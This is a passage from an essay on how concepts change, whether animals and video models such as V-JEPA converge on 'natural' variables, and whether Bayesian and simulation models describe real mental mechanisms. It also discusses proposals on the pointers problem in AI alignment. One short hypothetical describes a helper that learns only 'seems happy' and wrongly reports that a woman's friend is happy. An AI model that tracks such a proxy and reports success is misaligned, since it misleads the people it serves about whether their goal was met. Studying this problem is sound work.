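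Black did not need to know what heat was to distinguish it from temperature. Most of his contemporaries thought it was a fluid, and according to notes published by Le Moyne College, his results fit that idea as naturally as they fit the modern view that heat is the disorganised motion of particles.

A Florentine who wanted "more heat" might have wanted a higher temperature or a larger amount of heat. A quarter-litre cup of tea at 90 °C has a higher temperature than a 150-litre bath at 40 °C, but in a room at 20 °C the bath will give off about 170 times as much heat as it cools (150 × 20 against 0.25 × 70). The bath is better for warming the room, and the tea for scalding a pan clean. No single modern quantity replaces the old variable, so a helper who always took "degree of heat" to mean "temperature" would sometimes bring the wrong thing.

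Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues instead that "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, while scientists discovered more about it. His account is compatible with the previous one if they concern different periods. Once people have a concept of temperature separate from heat, they can learn that it depends on the motion of particles and still be thinking about the same quantity, just as people can learn about gold's protons and still be thinking about gold. The difficulty arises when the earlier concept failed to distinguish two things.

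### Old theories under new ones

People who learn a new theory may not lose the old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The table gives results for six of the ten fields the statements covered.

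| Subject | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

Across all ten subjects, accuracy averaged 84 per cent when intuition and science agreed. When they conflicted, accuracy averaged 63 per cent and people took about a third of a second longer to respond. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study in 2012, with 150 undergraduates according to Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction*. They again concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without replacing them.

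The results for evolution and mechanics are poor evidence for this, because people who score 50 per cent may never have learned the scientific theory. In other subjects, the delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. But people are slower to classify atypical members of almost any category, and coral is a less typical living thing than a fish. This could explain the delay even without a competing childhood theory.

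*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) confirmed the delay in two new groups of undergraduates and tested ways to reduce it. In the first group, of 100, correct answers took 124 milliseconds longer when science and intuition conflicted than when they agreed. Showing scientific diagrams between the statements made people more accurate but no faster. The second group, of 138, took a seven-minute tutorial about either life or matter. In the subject they studied, the accuracy gap between statements where science and intuition conflicted and statements where they agreed fell from 10 percentage points to 4. People also got faster, but equally so in the subject they had not studied, so the improvement in speed came from practice with the task. We would expect these results if the old intuition still comes to mind and people become better at overruling it.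 But people might also be slow to judge that coral is alive because it is an atypical living thing, which seven minutes of teaching would not change.

Scientists have the same trouble when they have to answer quickly. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked biology professors at Yale to judge whether things were alive, and found that they took longer and made more mistakes with plants than with animals. Kelemen and colleagues (2013) found that physical scientists under time pressure tended to accept unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as the claim that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. Shtulman and Young caution that these experts may have been answering questions outside their speciality. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells, for example, may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than other people do.

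People with Alzheimer's disease give the childhood answers even when they aren't hurried. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found that patients accepted statements such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink", which healthy people of the same age rejected. Zaitchik and Solomon (2008) found that patients classified moving things as alive. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* notes that these patients also explicitly defined life by motion, a definition that slow responses to untypical examples can't explain.

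Carey and Zaitchik attribute such mistakes to weakened inhibition, according to Harvard Magazine's *Is executive function foundational for conceptual learning, Harvard profs ask* (2014). On this view, people never lost the idea that moving things are alive, and can no longer suppress it. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites brain-imaging studies that fit this view, in which areas involved in inhibition are more active when people reason about counterintuitive science. However, the old theory may not have been stored. Patients may have lost the biology they learned at school and formed the idea again, since even infants use self-propelled movement as a cue to recognise an agent.

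### Do the core systems change?

That second explanation requires something permanent that can produce the idea again. Spelke holds that core knowledge is permanent. Mathematicians who learn to reason about spaces of many dimensions, for example, use the same brain systems that children and other adults use for simple numerical and geometric tasks. Two of her critics, Liu and Xu, point out that preschoolers form beliefs about objects and agents that contradict what infants seem to expect. Spelke replies that these are beliefs, which can change while the core system stays the same.

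Someone could use this reply to explain away any evidence of change. But Spelke also claims that the core systems have the same characteristic limits at every age, such as the small number of objects that people can track at once, so it would count against the theory if training removed such a limit. Carey also thinks that core systems last for life, but she thinks this has to be established by experiment. She points out that evolution can produce temporary systems. In chicks, for example, the brain mechanisms for learning to recognise their mother waste away after the first days of life.

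If Spelke and Carey are right, the concepts "object" and "agent" do not undergo conceptual change, but the concepts of most things people value can. "Alive", "heavy" and "hot", for example, belong to theories that people revise.

### Whether values follow

All these experiments measured people's beliefs, not their values. Hearing that a trait is genetic can shift people's attitudes to it, but hearing this changes a belief rather than a concept.

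The child who wanted to protect living things is a better test case. When she learns that plants are alive, she might start to care about them too, or she might decide that she had only ever cared about animals, or about things that can feel. Adults are more reluctant to harm a character the more they think it can feel, which suggests that learning biology will not make her care much more about grass. *Environmental judgment in early childhood* examines how young children's judgements about the environment relate to their understanding of living beings. A correlation between the two would not show whether learning that plants are alive makes children care about them, because older children are likely to be more advanced in both. Researchers could adapt the training studies by teaching half of a group of children that plants take in food and water to stay alive. Before and after the teaching,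 they could ask all the children how wrong it is to pull up a flower and what they would give up to save one.

Practices towards the dead raise a similar question. Shtulman and Young cite work by Paul Harris and others in which medical settings led people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, and religious settings led them to think of it as a spiritual transformation. A woman could therefore tell a doctor that her grandmother is gone and, an hour later, ask her grandmother for forgiveness at the grave. The work is evidence that the two ideas of death can coexist, but it doesn't show whether the woman would stop visiting the grave if she lost the religious idea altogether. To learn that, researchers would need to follow people through a loss of faith and record which practices they keep and the reasons they give.

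### When there are no ghosts

Suppose the woman lights incense to keep her grandmother's ghost content, and then becomes convinced there are no ghosts. John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski each proposed what an AI system trying to help her should do. Their proposals come from an online discussion of the pointers problem, and nobody has tested them on people.

Wentworth wants a general method for matching the variables in a person's model to things in the world. The method should report when it finds no match instead of returning a wrong one. It would report no match for the ghost, which would stop the helper from doing something absurd, such as making the woman believe that the ghost is content. He expects such failures to be rare but accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle them, so the woman still doesn't know what to do about the incense. The method would also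 need a second kind of warning for cases like "degree of heat", where it finds two partial matches.

Kosoy starts from the idea that a person is a learner, and has no single fixed model of the world. What stays fixed is a loosely specified ontology, a list of possible states with only partial rules about how one leads to another. The person's values, r, apply to these states. Any more detailed hypothesis h that the person later adopts must come with a map, f, from its own states to the original ones. The value of a detailed state s is then

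value of s under h = r(f(s)).

This works well for the diamond-making agent, whose values carry over if f maps every nucleus with six protons to "carbon". It also works for the ghost if the woman's ontology always included the state "no ghost" and r gives it a value. But if the only states are "content" and "restless", f must assign one of them to a world that has no ghost. Under one hypothesis the ghost might be content whenever incense is burning, and under another it might be restless, and she could not decide between them by observation. Kosoy acknowledges that such ambiguities are an open problem.

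Carey's work raises another doubt, because it suggests that people's ontologies change. Spelke's core systems might be a part that stays fixed, but they are probably too sparse to distinguish a contented ghost from a restless one.

Demski thinks outsiders shouldn't impose a solution, because the person has preferences about how to handle the change. People have often had to cope with discovering that something they valued wasn't real. The helper should learn what ways of coping they would endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they actually do. Demski imagines a community where almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might not trust their first reactions. They would want time and help to think it through.

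Of the three proposals, only this one gives the woman a way to proceed when her old ideas didn't cover a world without ghosts. She might conclude that she wanted to honour her grandmother and keep lighting incense for that reason, or she might decide to spend the money on her living relatives. But she could endorse different answers at different times. If the old belief still comes to mind at the graveside, as the idea that moving things are alive still seems to occur to biologists, she may endorse the incense there and think it pointless at home. A helper would need a reason to trust one judgement over the other, and if she has to endorse that reason too, her answer may again depend on where she is.

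## Whether other animals and artificial learners find the same variables

A helper who knew nothing of ghosts could watch a woman light incense for years without working out whom it was for. The helper would probably understand if she wanted to keep a vase from breaking, because almost anyone who deals with solid things needs some concept of an object that holds together. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends this reasoning beyond solid objects. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain compact summaries of what is relevant for prediction. If the hypothesis holds for the things people value, other animals and AI systems should often have variables for them too.

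### Two conditions for a natural variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times. Call the first 500 results X₁, the last 500 X₂, and the coin's bias towards heads Λ. The bias is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the bias, the first batch gives no further help in predicting the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
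- Redundancy: either batch is enough to work out the bias. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after seeing the first batch.

Informally, a variable is redundant if it can be worked out from any large share of the parts, as a die's bias can be from any 999 of 1,000 rolls. The formal condition is stricter, because each part has to reveal the variable on its own. A single toss gives almost no information about a coin's bias, so the parts have to be batches of tosses. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, each batch will usually give an estimate within four percentage points of that.

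The two conditions matter because they guarantee translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Because Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it must carry all the information the two batches share. If each batch alone reveals Alice's variable, that shared information includes her variable, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either batch itself as his variable, so Alice has her guarantee only if each batch reveals hers.

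In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes only which side came up more often in each. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the majority in one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. A fair toss has one bit of uncertainty. It follows that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. Carol can't work out the bias from the majority, because a majority of heads fits any bias towards heads.

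None of this proves that minds will converge. The theorem gives conditions under which two minds that already make the same predictions can translate each other's variables. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain what the parts share. Whether real learners do so is an empirical question.

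### The argument from animals

Other animals seem to provide a test. The argument has four premises:

1. If a variable is natural, very different learners should tend to arrive at it.
2. If it is only a human way of thinking, they mostly should not.
3. Some animals represent the same variable as people do.
4. They arrived at it independently of people.

The last premise is the weakest. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, so the two species may have inherited a shared concept from a common ancestor, in which case it should count as one discovery, not two. The human lineage separated from that of chickens about 320 million years ago, and from those of octopuses and insects more than 500 million years ago. An ancient inherited concept is still some evidence, since evolution would probably not have kept a useless way of representing the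 world for so long, but independent evolution or learning from different data is better evidence.

The third premise also has a problem, because researchers look for human variables in animals and could easily miss variables that people lack. Some fish, for example, detect nearby objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. A list of the animals that pass tests for human variables will therefore make minds seem to converge more than they do.

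### Chicks that have never seen anything hidden

Newborn chicks are useful because experimenters can control everything the chicks see from hatching, which nobody could do with a human infant. Chicks also become attached to the first conspicuous moving object they see (imprinting) and will try to rejoin it.

Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks individually, each with a small object as its companion. The chicks got used to rejoining the object when it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, after the object had disappeared, they faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have hidden it. The chicks consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object, so they had not learned that it was solid by bumping into it.

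Justin Wood and colleagues (2024), who included Spelke, raised chicks in a virtual world shown on screens. Some chicks had never seen one object hide another, but they passed tests of whether a hidden object continues to exist. Other chicks saw an object go out of sight in one place and reappear in another thousands of times, and never saw it behave normally, but they acted like chicks raised with normal objects. A learner that only picked up the most common pattern would have expected the object to reappear in the other place.

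The chick experiments are stronger evidence that object permanence can be inborn than any study of human infants, who have months of experience before researchers test them. But they are limited evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the chicks did not learn the variable from what they saw and may have inherited it from an ancestor they share with humans. The evidence would be better if birds and mammals had evolved it separately, but the experiments can't show whether they did.

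Chicks may also have a simple notion of an agent. Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues (2010) showed newly hatched chicks one object launching another, and the chicks preferred to approach the object that had moved by itself.

### Do apes understand false beliefs?

Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans an adapted version of the test Southgate had used with two-year-olds. The apes watched films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a man in a King Kong costume hit another man and hid in one of two haystacks. While his victim was away, he moved to the other haystack and then left the scene. When the victim came back to hit him, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where the victim would expect him to be.

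Cecilia Heyes argued that the apes might have been responding to colours and movements in the films rather than to anything about minds. Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the apes no longer anticipated events in the same way. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but the apes may still have been using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

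Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) designed a test whose results this rule alone does not explain. Each ape first handled one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance, one opaque and the other see-through. The apes then watched a man stand behind such a barrier while someone else moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier anticipated that he would search in the wrong place. They had apparently used their own experience to work out what he could see. A sceptic can still say that the apes inferred what he had seen and applied a rule about searching, without attributing a belief to him.

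Studies conflict on whether monkeys track false beliefs. Drew Marticorena and colleagues (2011) found that rhesus monkeys expected an informed person to search in the right place but had no expectation about where a person with a false belief would search. Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues (2020) reported that Japanese macaques did anticipate actions based on false beliefs, and that suppressing part of the medial prefrontal cortex removed the effect. Since the toddler version of the test failed to replicate, similar tests in much smaller groups of apes and monkeys also need replication.

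There is better evidence that apes keep track of others' ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) found that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where it was. But all this evidence comes from close relatives of humans, so we would learn little about whether belief is a natural variable even from a conclusive result.

### More distant relatives

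Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, are a better test because their intelligence probably evolved separately from that of apes. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues (2016) taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room. The ravens then hid food while recordings of another raven played in that room. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food as if the other bird could see them. No other bird was visible, so they could not have been reacting to its gaze.

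Alex Taylor and colleagues (2012) tested whether New Caledonian crows infer hidden causes. A stick poked out from behind a curtain near some food. The crows were more wary afterwards when they had not seen a person leave from behind the curtain than when they had, as though whatever had moved the stick might still be there. But critics pointed out that all the crows had experienced the two conditions in the same order, which could explain the difference.

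The evidence from invertebrates is the most independent but also the scarcest. Cwyn Solvi and colleagues (2020) trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by sight alone, and the bees could then do so by touch in the dark. They seem to represent shape as something that either sense can detect, which resembles the redundancy condition. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson (2017) let *Portia africana*, a spider that hunts other spiders, see its prey before taking a detour that hid the prey from view. The spiders were less likely to continue the hunt if the number of prey had changed when the prey came back into view. Martin Wells (1964) showed that octopuses could go down an opaque corridor to reach a crab they could no longer see, though they might do this by keeping to one wall.

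The table ranks the variables by how widely researchers have found them.

| Variable | Evidence in other animals |
|---|---|
| Objects that continue when hidden | Good in chicks, corvids and primates; suggestive in spiders and octopuses |
| Agents and goals | Good in apes and monkeys; chicks prefer things that move by themselves |
| What others can see or know | Good in apes and monkeys; ravens are the best independent case |
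| Causes | Mixed: disputed in crows, and baboons sorted launches by gaps in time and space rather than by causation |
| False beliefs | Disputed in apes and monkeys |
| Hidden natures of kinds | Very little: rhesus monkeys expected an apple disguised as a coconut to be apple inside |
| Originals valued above exact copies; true selves | No clear evidence |

Low ranks partly reflect how hard the tests are to run. Researchers can't ask an animal, for example, whether a reformed thief has become his true self. Even so, the highest-ranked variables are those that appear earliest in human infants, and the lowest-ranked include much of what people care about most.

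### Video models and the older tests

Artificial learners did not evolve, so any variable they share with people must come from their design or their data. The best-known case is V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns from ordinary video with no explicit instruction about objects. Its encoder turns the video into an internal representation, and its predictor fills in the representation of whatever the researchers have masked.

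*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the video model V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, using its prediction error as a counterpart to infants' looking time. On the IntPhys benchmark, the error was higher for the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs, where chance is 50. V-JEPA scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks. A smaller version scored between 71 and 86 per cent on object permanence across the three benchmarks, against 51 to 54 per cent for untrained networks, but showed no significant gain on solidity. A model trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance.

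Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system need not have core knowledge built in to understand intuitive physics. Their result shows that video contains enough information for a system to learn to pass some tests of object permanence, but not how chicks or infants acquire object permanence. The chicks in the virtual world apparently didn't learn it this way.

But impossible events also tend to involve unusual movement, which could raise the prediction error by itself. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) checked this by mirroring clips, turning them upside down or playing them backwards. Mirroring leaves an event as possible as it was, while the other two changes can make it impossible, for example by making a ball fall upwards. On one benchmark, V-JEPA's errors rose for the upside-down and reversed clips, as they should, but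 on IntPhys they rose for the mirror images instead.

### Where harder tests leave the models

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has two pairs of clips, and an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. The table gives each model's best accuracy on the old and new benchmarks.

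| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | not reported | 96% |

Accuracy is also lower on IntPhys 2 than on older benchmarks when researchers read a model's internal states instead of its prediction error. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible clips in two older benchmarks. It was 81 per cent accurate when it read the internal states of the best video-generating model they studied, and 71 per cent accurate with a version of V-JEPA 2. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) used a similar classifier to read V-JEPA 2's internal states on IntPhys 2 and got only 58 per cent.

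A low score can mean that a model lacks a variable or that the test fails to detect it. To find out which was true of V-JEPA 2, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined its internal representations. They hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encoder's representation of two worlds, one with the ball still there and one without it. In one version of the model, the output was closer to the world with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The encoder's representation still contained information about the hidden ball, but the predictor was not using it. When far more of the scene was masked, as in the model's original training, this version's predictor continued to represent the ball for 1.1 seconds.

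Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model represents. Hristov and colleagues showed V-JEPA 2 a sphere that fell towards a platform or a gap, then either stopped or kept falling. Stopping produced more error than continuing to fall in both cases, even though a platform should stop the sphere. Researchers who study infants face the same difficulty when infants look longer at both novel and impossible movements.

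Training can supply the missing ability to keep track of hidden objects, at least in simple scenes. Xie and Alanwar gave the predictor 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes in which a box closed over a ball, and the share of scenes in which it kept the ball rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Its IntPhys score also rose, from 84 to 93 per cent, but training without any boxes raised the score too, so the benchmark was not measuring this ability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, trained a video generator on 1.5 million clips about hidden and solid objects. It came third of 14 models in blind comparisons by 20 people, but that ranking is based on which videos people preferred and does not measure how often a model got the physics right.

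More lifelike experience has not yet been enough to teach models intuitive physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. They suggest that models may need to act as well as watch. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested a simple form of this with block towers. One group of models learned by trial and error and the other from correct examples. In both groups, models that had learned to centre a block on top of a tower scored almost 20 out of 20 on that task, but about zero when the block lay on the floor beside the tower and they had to line it up in the same way.

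These failures don't refute the hypothesis, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the two minds make equally good predictions. A model that can't predict where a hidden ball will come out doesn't meet that assumption. But a defender of the hypothesis could excuse any failure this way. A fairer test would be to state in advance that models should represent hidden objects more clearly as their predictions improve, and then check this in a series of models.

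The successes aren't fully independent evidence either, because people filmed the training videos and usually pointed the camera at objects that mattered to them. It would be stronger evidence if a model found the same variables after learning from a robot's unselected recordings, or through senses people don't have.

### Objections to the hypothesis

One objection is that useful summaries depend on who is using them. A frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving spot can eat well without representing a fly that continues to exist behind a leaf. The theorem doesn't resolve this objection because it requires both minds to divide what they observe into the same parts, and a bat that hears echoes may not have the same parts as a person who sees light.

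There may also be no natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and they add that the interesting cases are usually approximate. For example, a cat's breed may be hard to tell from one paw, so breed fails the strict condition if the parts are paws and ears, but it may pass if each part is a whole cat from the same litter. A critic can fairly ask who chooses the parts, since choosing them to suit the answer would make the hypothesis empty.

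*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, gives formal proofs of some of his results but criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Wentworth has accepted that several of his main claims lacked theoretical support. According to *calculating natural latents via resampling*, its redundancy condition is stronger than the one in his earlier posts, so evidence for the earlier, looser definition doesn't automatically support the new one.

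### Natural variables that people do not value

Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not care about a given natural variable. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas, because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, but few people value a temperature for its own sake.

Two minds can also represent the same variable but value it in opposite ways. Krupenye and Brian Hare (2018) showed bonobos animations of characters who helped or hindered another. The bonobos tended to prefer the hinderers, perhaps because they saw the hinderers as dominant. An AI system could likewise learn exactly what a climber is trying to do without wanting the climber to succeed.

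Other things people value fail the redundancy condition. No part of a stolen bicycle distinguishes it from a perfect copy, so a learner that studied only bicycles would have no reason to represent which one belonged to whom. A learner could work out who owned which bicycle from receipts, photographs and neighbours' memories, but only if it had a reason to look at them.

The hardest cases are those in which a natural variable is close to the one people value. If a woman wants her friend to be happy, a helper could learn to track whether he seems happy. This is easy to learn because his smile, voice and posture usually agree, and for most people on most days it matches how they feel. But when he hides his unhappiness, all three signs still agree, and a helper that had learned only "seems happy" would wrongly report that the woman had what she wanted.

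## Whether the variables in the models exist in the mind

A model can predict everything a woman says about her friend's happiness even if nothing in her head corresponds to the model's variable for happiness. Three claims about such models are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a model containing the variable predicts people's judgements. A stronger claim is that people compute something equivalent to the variable, so that some mental state changes when the evidence changes and affects other judgements as the model predicts. The strongest is that the brain holds a separate state for each variable, which a researcher could in principle alter without altering the others.

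In the example at the start, Bayes's rule took the woman from 50 to 75 per cent confidence that her smiling friend was happy. But she would give the same answer if she had merely noticed that three out of four smiling people are happy. We can separate these explanations by changing what she thinks beforehand. If she hears that he has lost his job, and now gives him only a 20 per cent chance of being happy, Bayes's rule says the smile should raise this to 43 per cent (0.18 / 0.42). If she is relying on the remembered figure, she will still say 75. An answer near 43 would suggest that she combines a prior with the evidence, though it wouldn't show how her brain does so.

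### Levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. A computational explanation describes what problem the system solves and why. An algorithmic explanation describes how the system represents information and the steps it takes. An implementation explanation describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which a customer picks things up. It could do the sum in decimal or binary, with cogs or circuits, and a customer who sees only the totals can't tell which.

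Most Bayesian models describe the computational level. Matt Jones and Bradley Love started a long dispute in 2011 by arguing that a good fit at this level shows little about the mind. A modeller chooses the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and different choices can give the same answer. For example, a prior of 50 per cent that the friend is happy, combined with evidence three times as likely if the friend is happy, gives 75 per cent confidence. A prior of 25 per cent with evidence nine times as likely gives the same result. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), their reply to commentators, Jones and Love called work that neglects psychological mechanism "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and favoured a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that studies rational inference and mechanism together.

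Several Bayesian modellers replied that nobody was a fundamentalist, and that they already compared rival models and studied algorithms. Gopnik went further in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*. She proposed that children really have representations that researchers can characterise as causal models, and that Bayesian inference is one way children learn them. This is a claim about what children compute, so evidence about mechanism could refute it.

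Comparing models helps, but it is evidence only against the alternatives included in the comparison. For example, the food-truck model was much better than its weakened versions at inferring beliefs, but hardly better than the motion heuristic.

### A physics engine in the head

Physical reasoning is a good place to look for mechanism because researchers have proposed a specific one. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, suggested that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model

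1. shifts each block slightly at random, because nobody sees exactly where things are,
2. adds a small random force, such as a breeze or a light tap,
3. runs the tower forward under gravity and friction, and
4. repeats this many times and averages the proportion of blocks that fall.

The researchers asked groups of 10 to 13 people different questions about such scenes. The table shows how closely people's average answers correlated with the complete model and with a version that leaves something out.

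| Question | Full model | Weakened model | What the weakened model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Mass |
| Which way will that tower fall? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Mass |
| Which colour of block will fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
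| The same, when people know the direction of the bump | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

One tower was delicately balanced but would have stayed up. People rated it among the least stable, as the full model predicted, because almost any small shift would bring it down.

The model fit the answers to more than one task with the same amount of uncertainty about the blocks' positions. The researchers changed only what each new task required, such as the size of the bump. This partly answers Jones and Love's worry about freely chosen assumptions. Combinations of visible features, such as the height of a tower, had to be refitted for each experiment and still did worse.

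Battaglia and colleagues also estimated how many simulations people run. If a tower falls in 80 per cent of runs, an estimate from n runs has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

which is 0.18 for five runs and 0.04 for a hundred. People who run few simulations should therefore give more variable answers when they see the same tower again. The variation in people's answers matched three to seven runs. But people's attention and their use of the rating scale also vary, and a model that blames all the variation on sampling will underestimate the number of runs.

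None of this identifies the steps people take. *Life and Understanding* questions whether the engine is a theory of the brain just because it uses elementary rules, random variation and rough calculation, since a calculation about two weights on a plank could use all three. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents behavioural evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physics, but accepts that this resource could apply general rules instead of running simulations.

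### Errors that counting simulations cannot produce

If people judge probabilities by counting simulated outcomes, they should never think that two events together are more likely than one of them alone, because any run that contains both events also contains each one. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found that people do make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, about physical events.

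They showed 60 people short films of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. The films stopped before the two could collide. On average, people gave the sphere a 37 per cent chance of ending up on the grass, and a 45 per cent chance of being hit by the cannonball and then ending up on the grass. People might have read the longer question as "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is it to land on the grass?", so the researchers tried three wordings with another 180 people. The gap was again about 7 points, and the wording made no detectable difference.

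A third experiment found gaps of 4 to 10 points with other scenes, including a still picture of a tower. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some new tasks produced the error and others did not. In follow-up work, participants who made larger conjunction errors about people's traits also tended to make larger ones about dice, but not about physical events. Conjunction errors about physical events may therefore have a separate cause.

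*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports two other failures. People often reversed the order of events in their predictions, and they routinely lost track of which object was which. The second failure is surprising because even four-month-olds can tell objects apart by their paths. A person can evidently care which bicycle is hers even if she doesn't keep track of objects in every physical prediction.

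### Simulating only part of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, tried to save the simulation theory by supposing that people leave things out. A question about the cannonball makes people simulate it, but a question that mentions only the sphere may not. Let h be the chance that the cannonball hits the sphere, g₁ the chance of grass after a hit, g₀ the chance of grass without one, and s the chance that someone simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Then

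P(grass) = s × [h × g₁ + (1 − h) × g₀] + (1 − s) × g₀

P(hit and grass) = h × g₁.

Suppose the sphere starts above the hole, with h = 0.8, g₁ = 0.9 and g₀ = 0.1. Someone who always simulates the cannonball gives 74 per cent for grass and 72 per cent for both events, which is consistent. At s = 0.87, the average answer for grass falls to 66 per cent, below the 72 per cent for both. If the sphere starts above the grass instead, so that g₀ is also 0.9, the error disappears, because the sphere will probably land on grass either way.

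Sixty people judged 15 scenes that varied in this way. They made the conjunction error in scenes like the original ones, by 9 points on average, but not across the whole set. The model's predicted gaps correlated at 0.91 with the real ones when s was 0.87. It predicted little or no error in some scenes where people did make it, so partial simulation is probably not the only cause.

The fit is also only indirect evidence of simulation, because Bass and colleagues took h, g₁ and g₀ from their participants' ratings. The model therefore explains how people combine these estimates, but not how they make them. People could estimate each quantity with a rule of thumb and still forget the cannonball 13 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that toddlers who ignore a shelf when they search for a dropped ball may also be leaving the shelf out of their simulation.

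### Rough bodies in place of exact shapes

A mental physics engine could also save effort by simplifying objects. Video games often draw a detailed cup on the screen but use a rough block to calculate what it hits. Yichen Li and colleagues (2023) found signs that people do something similar. In one experiment, 178 people watched one shape move towards another, which disappeared before the collision, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They pressed it about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading for a hollow in the other shape rather than a bulge, as though they had partly filled in the hollow. In another experiment, 50 people were worse at noticing a small addition inside a hollow than one on a bulge.

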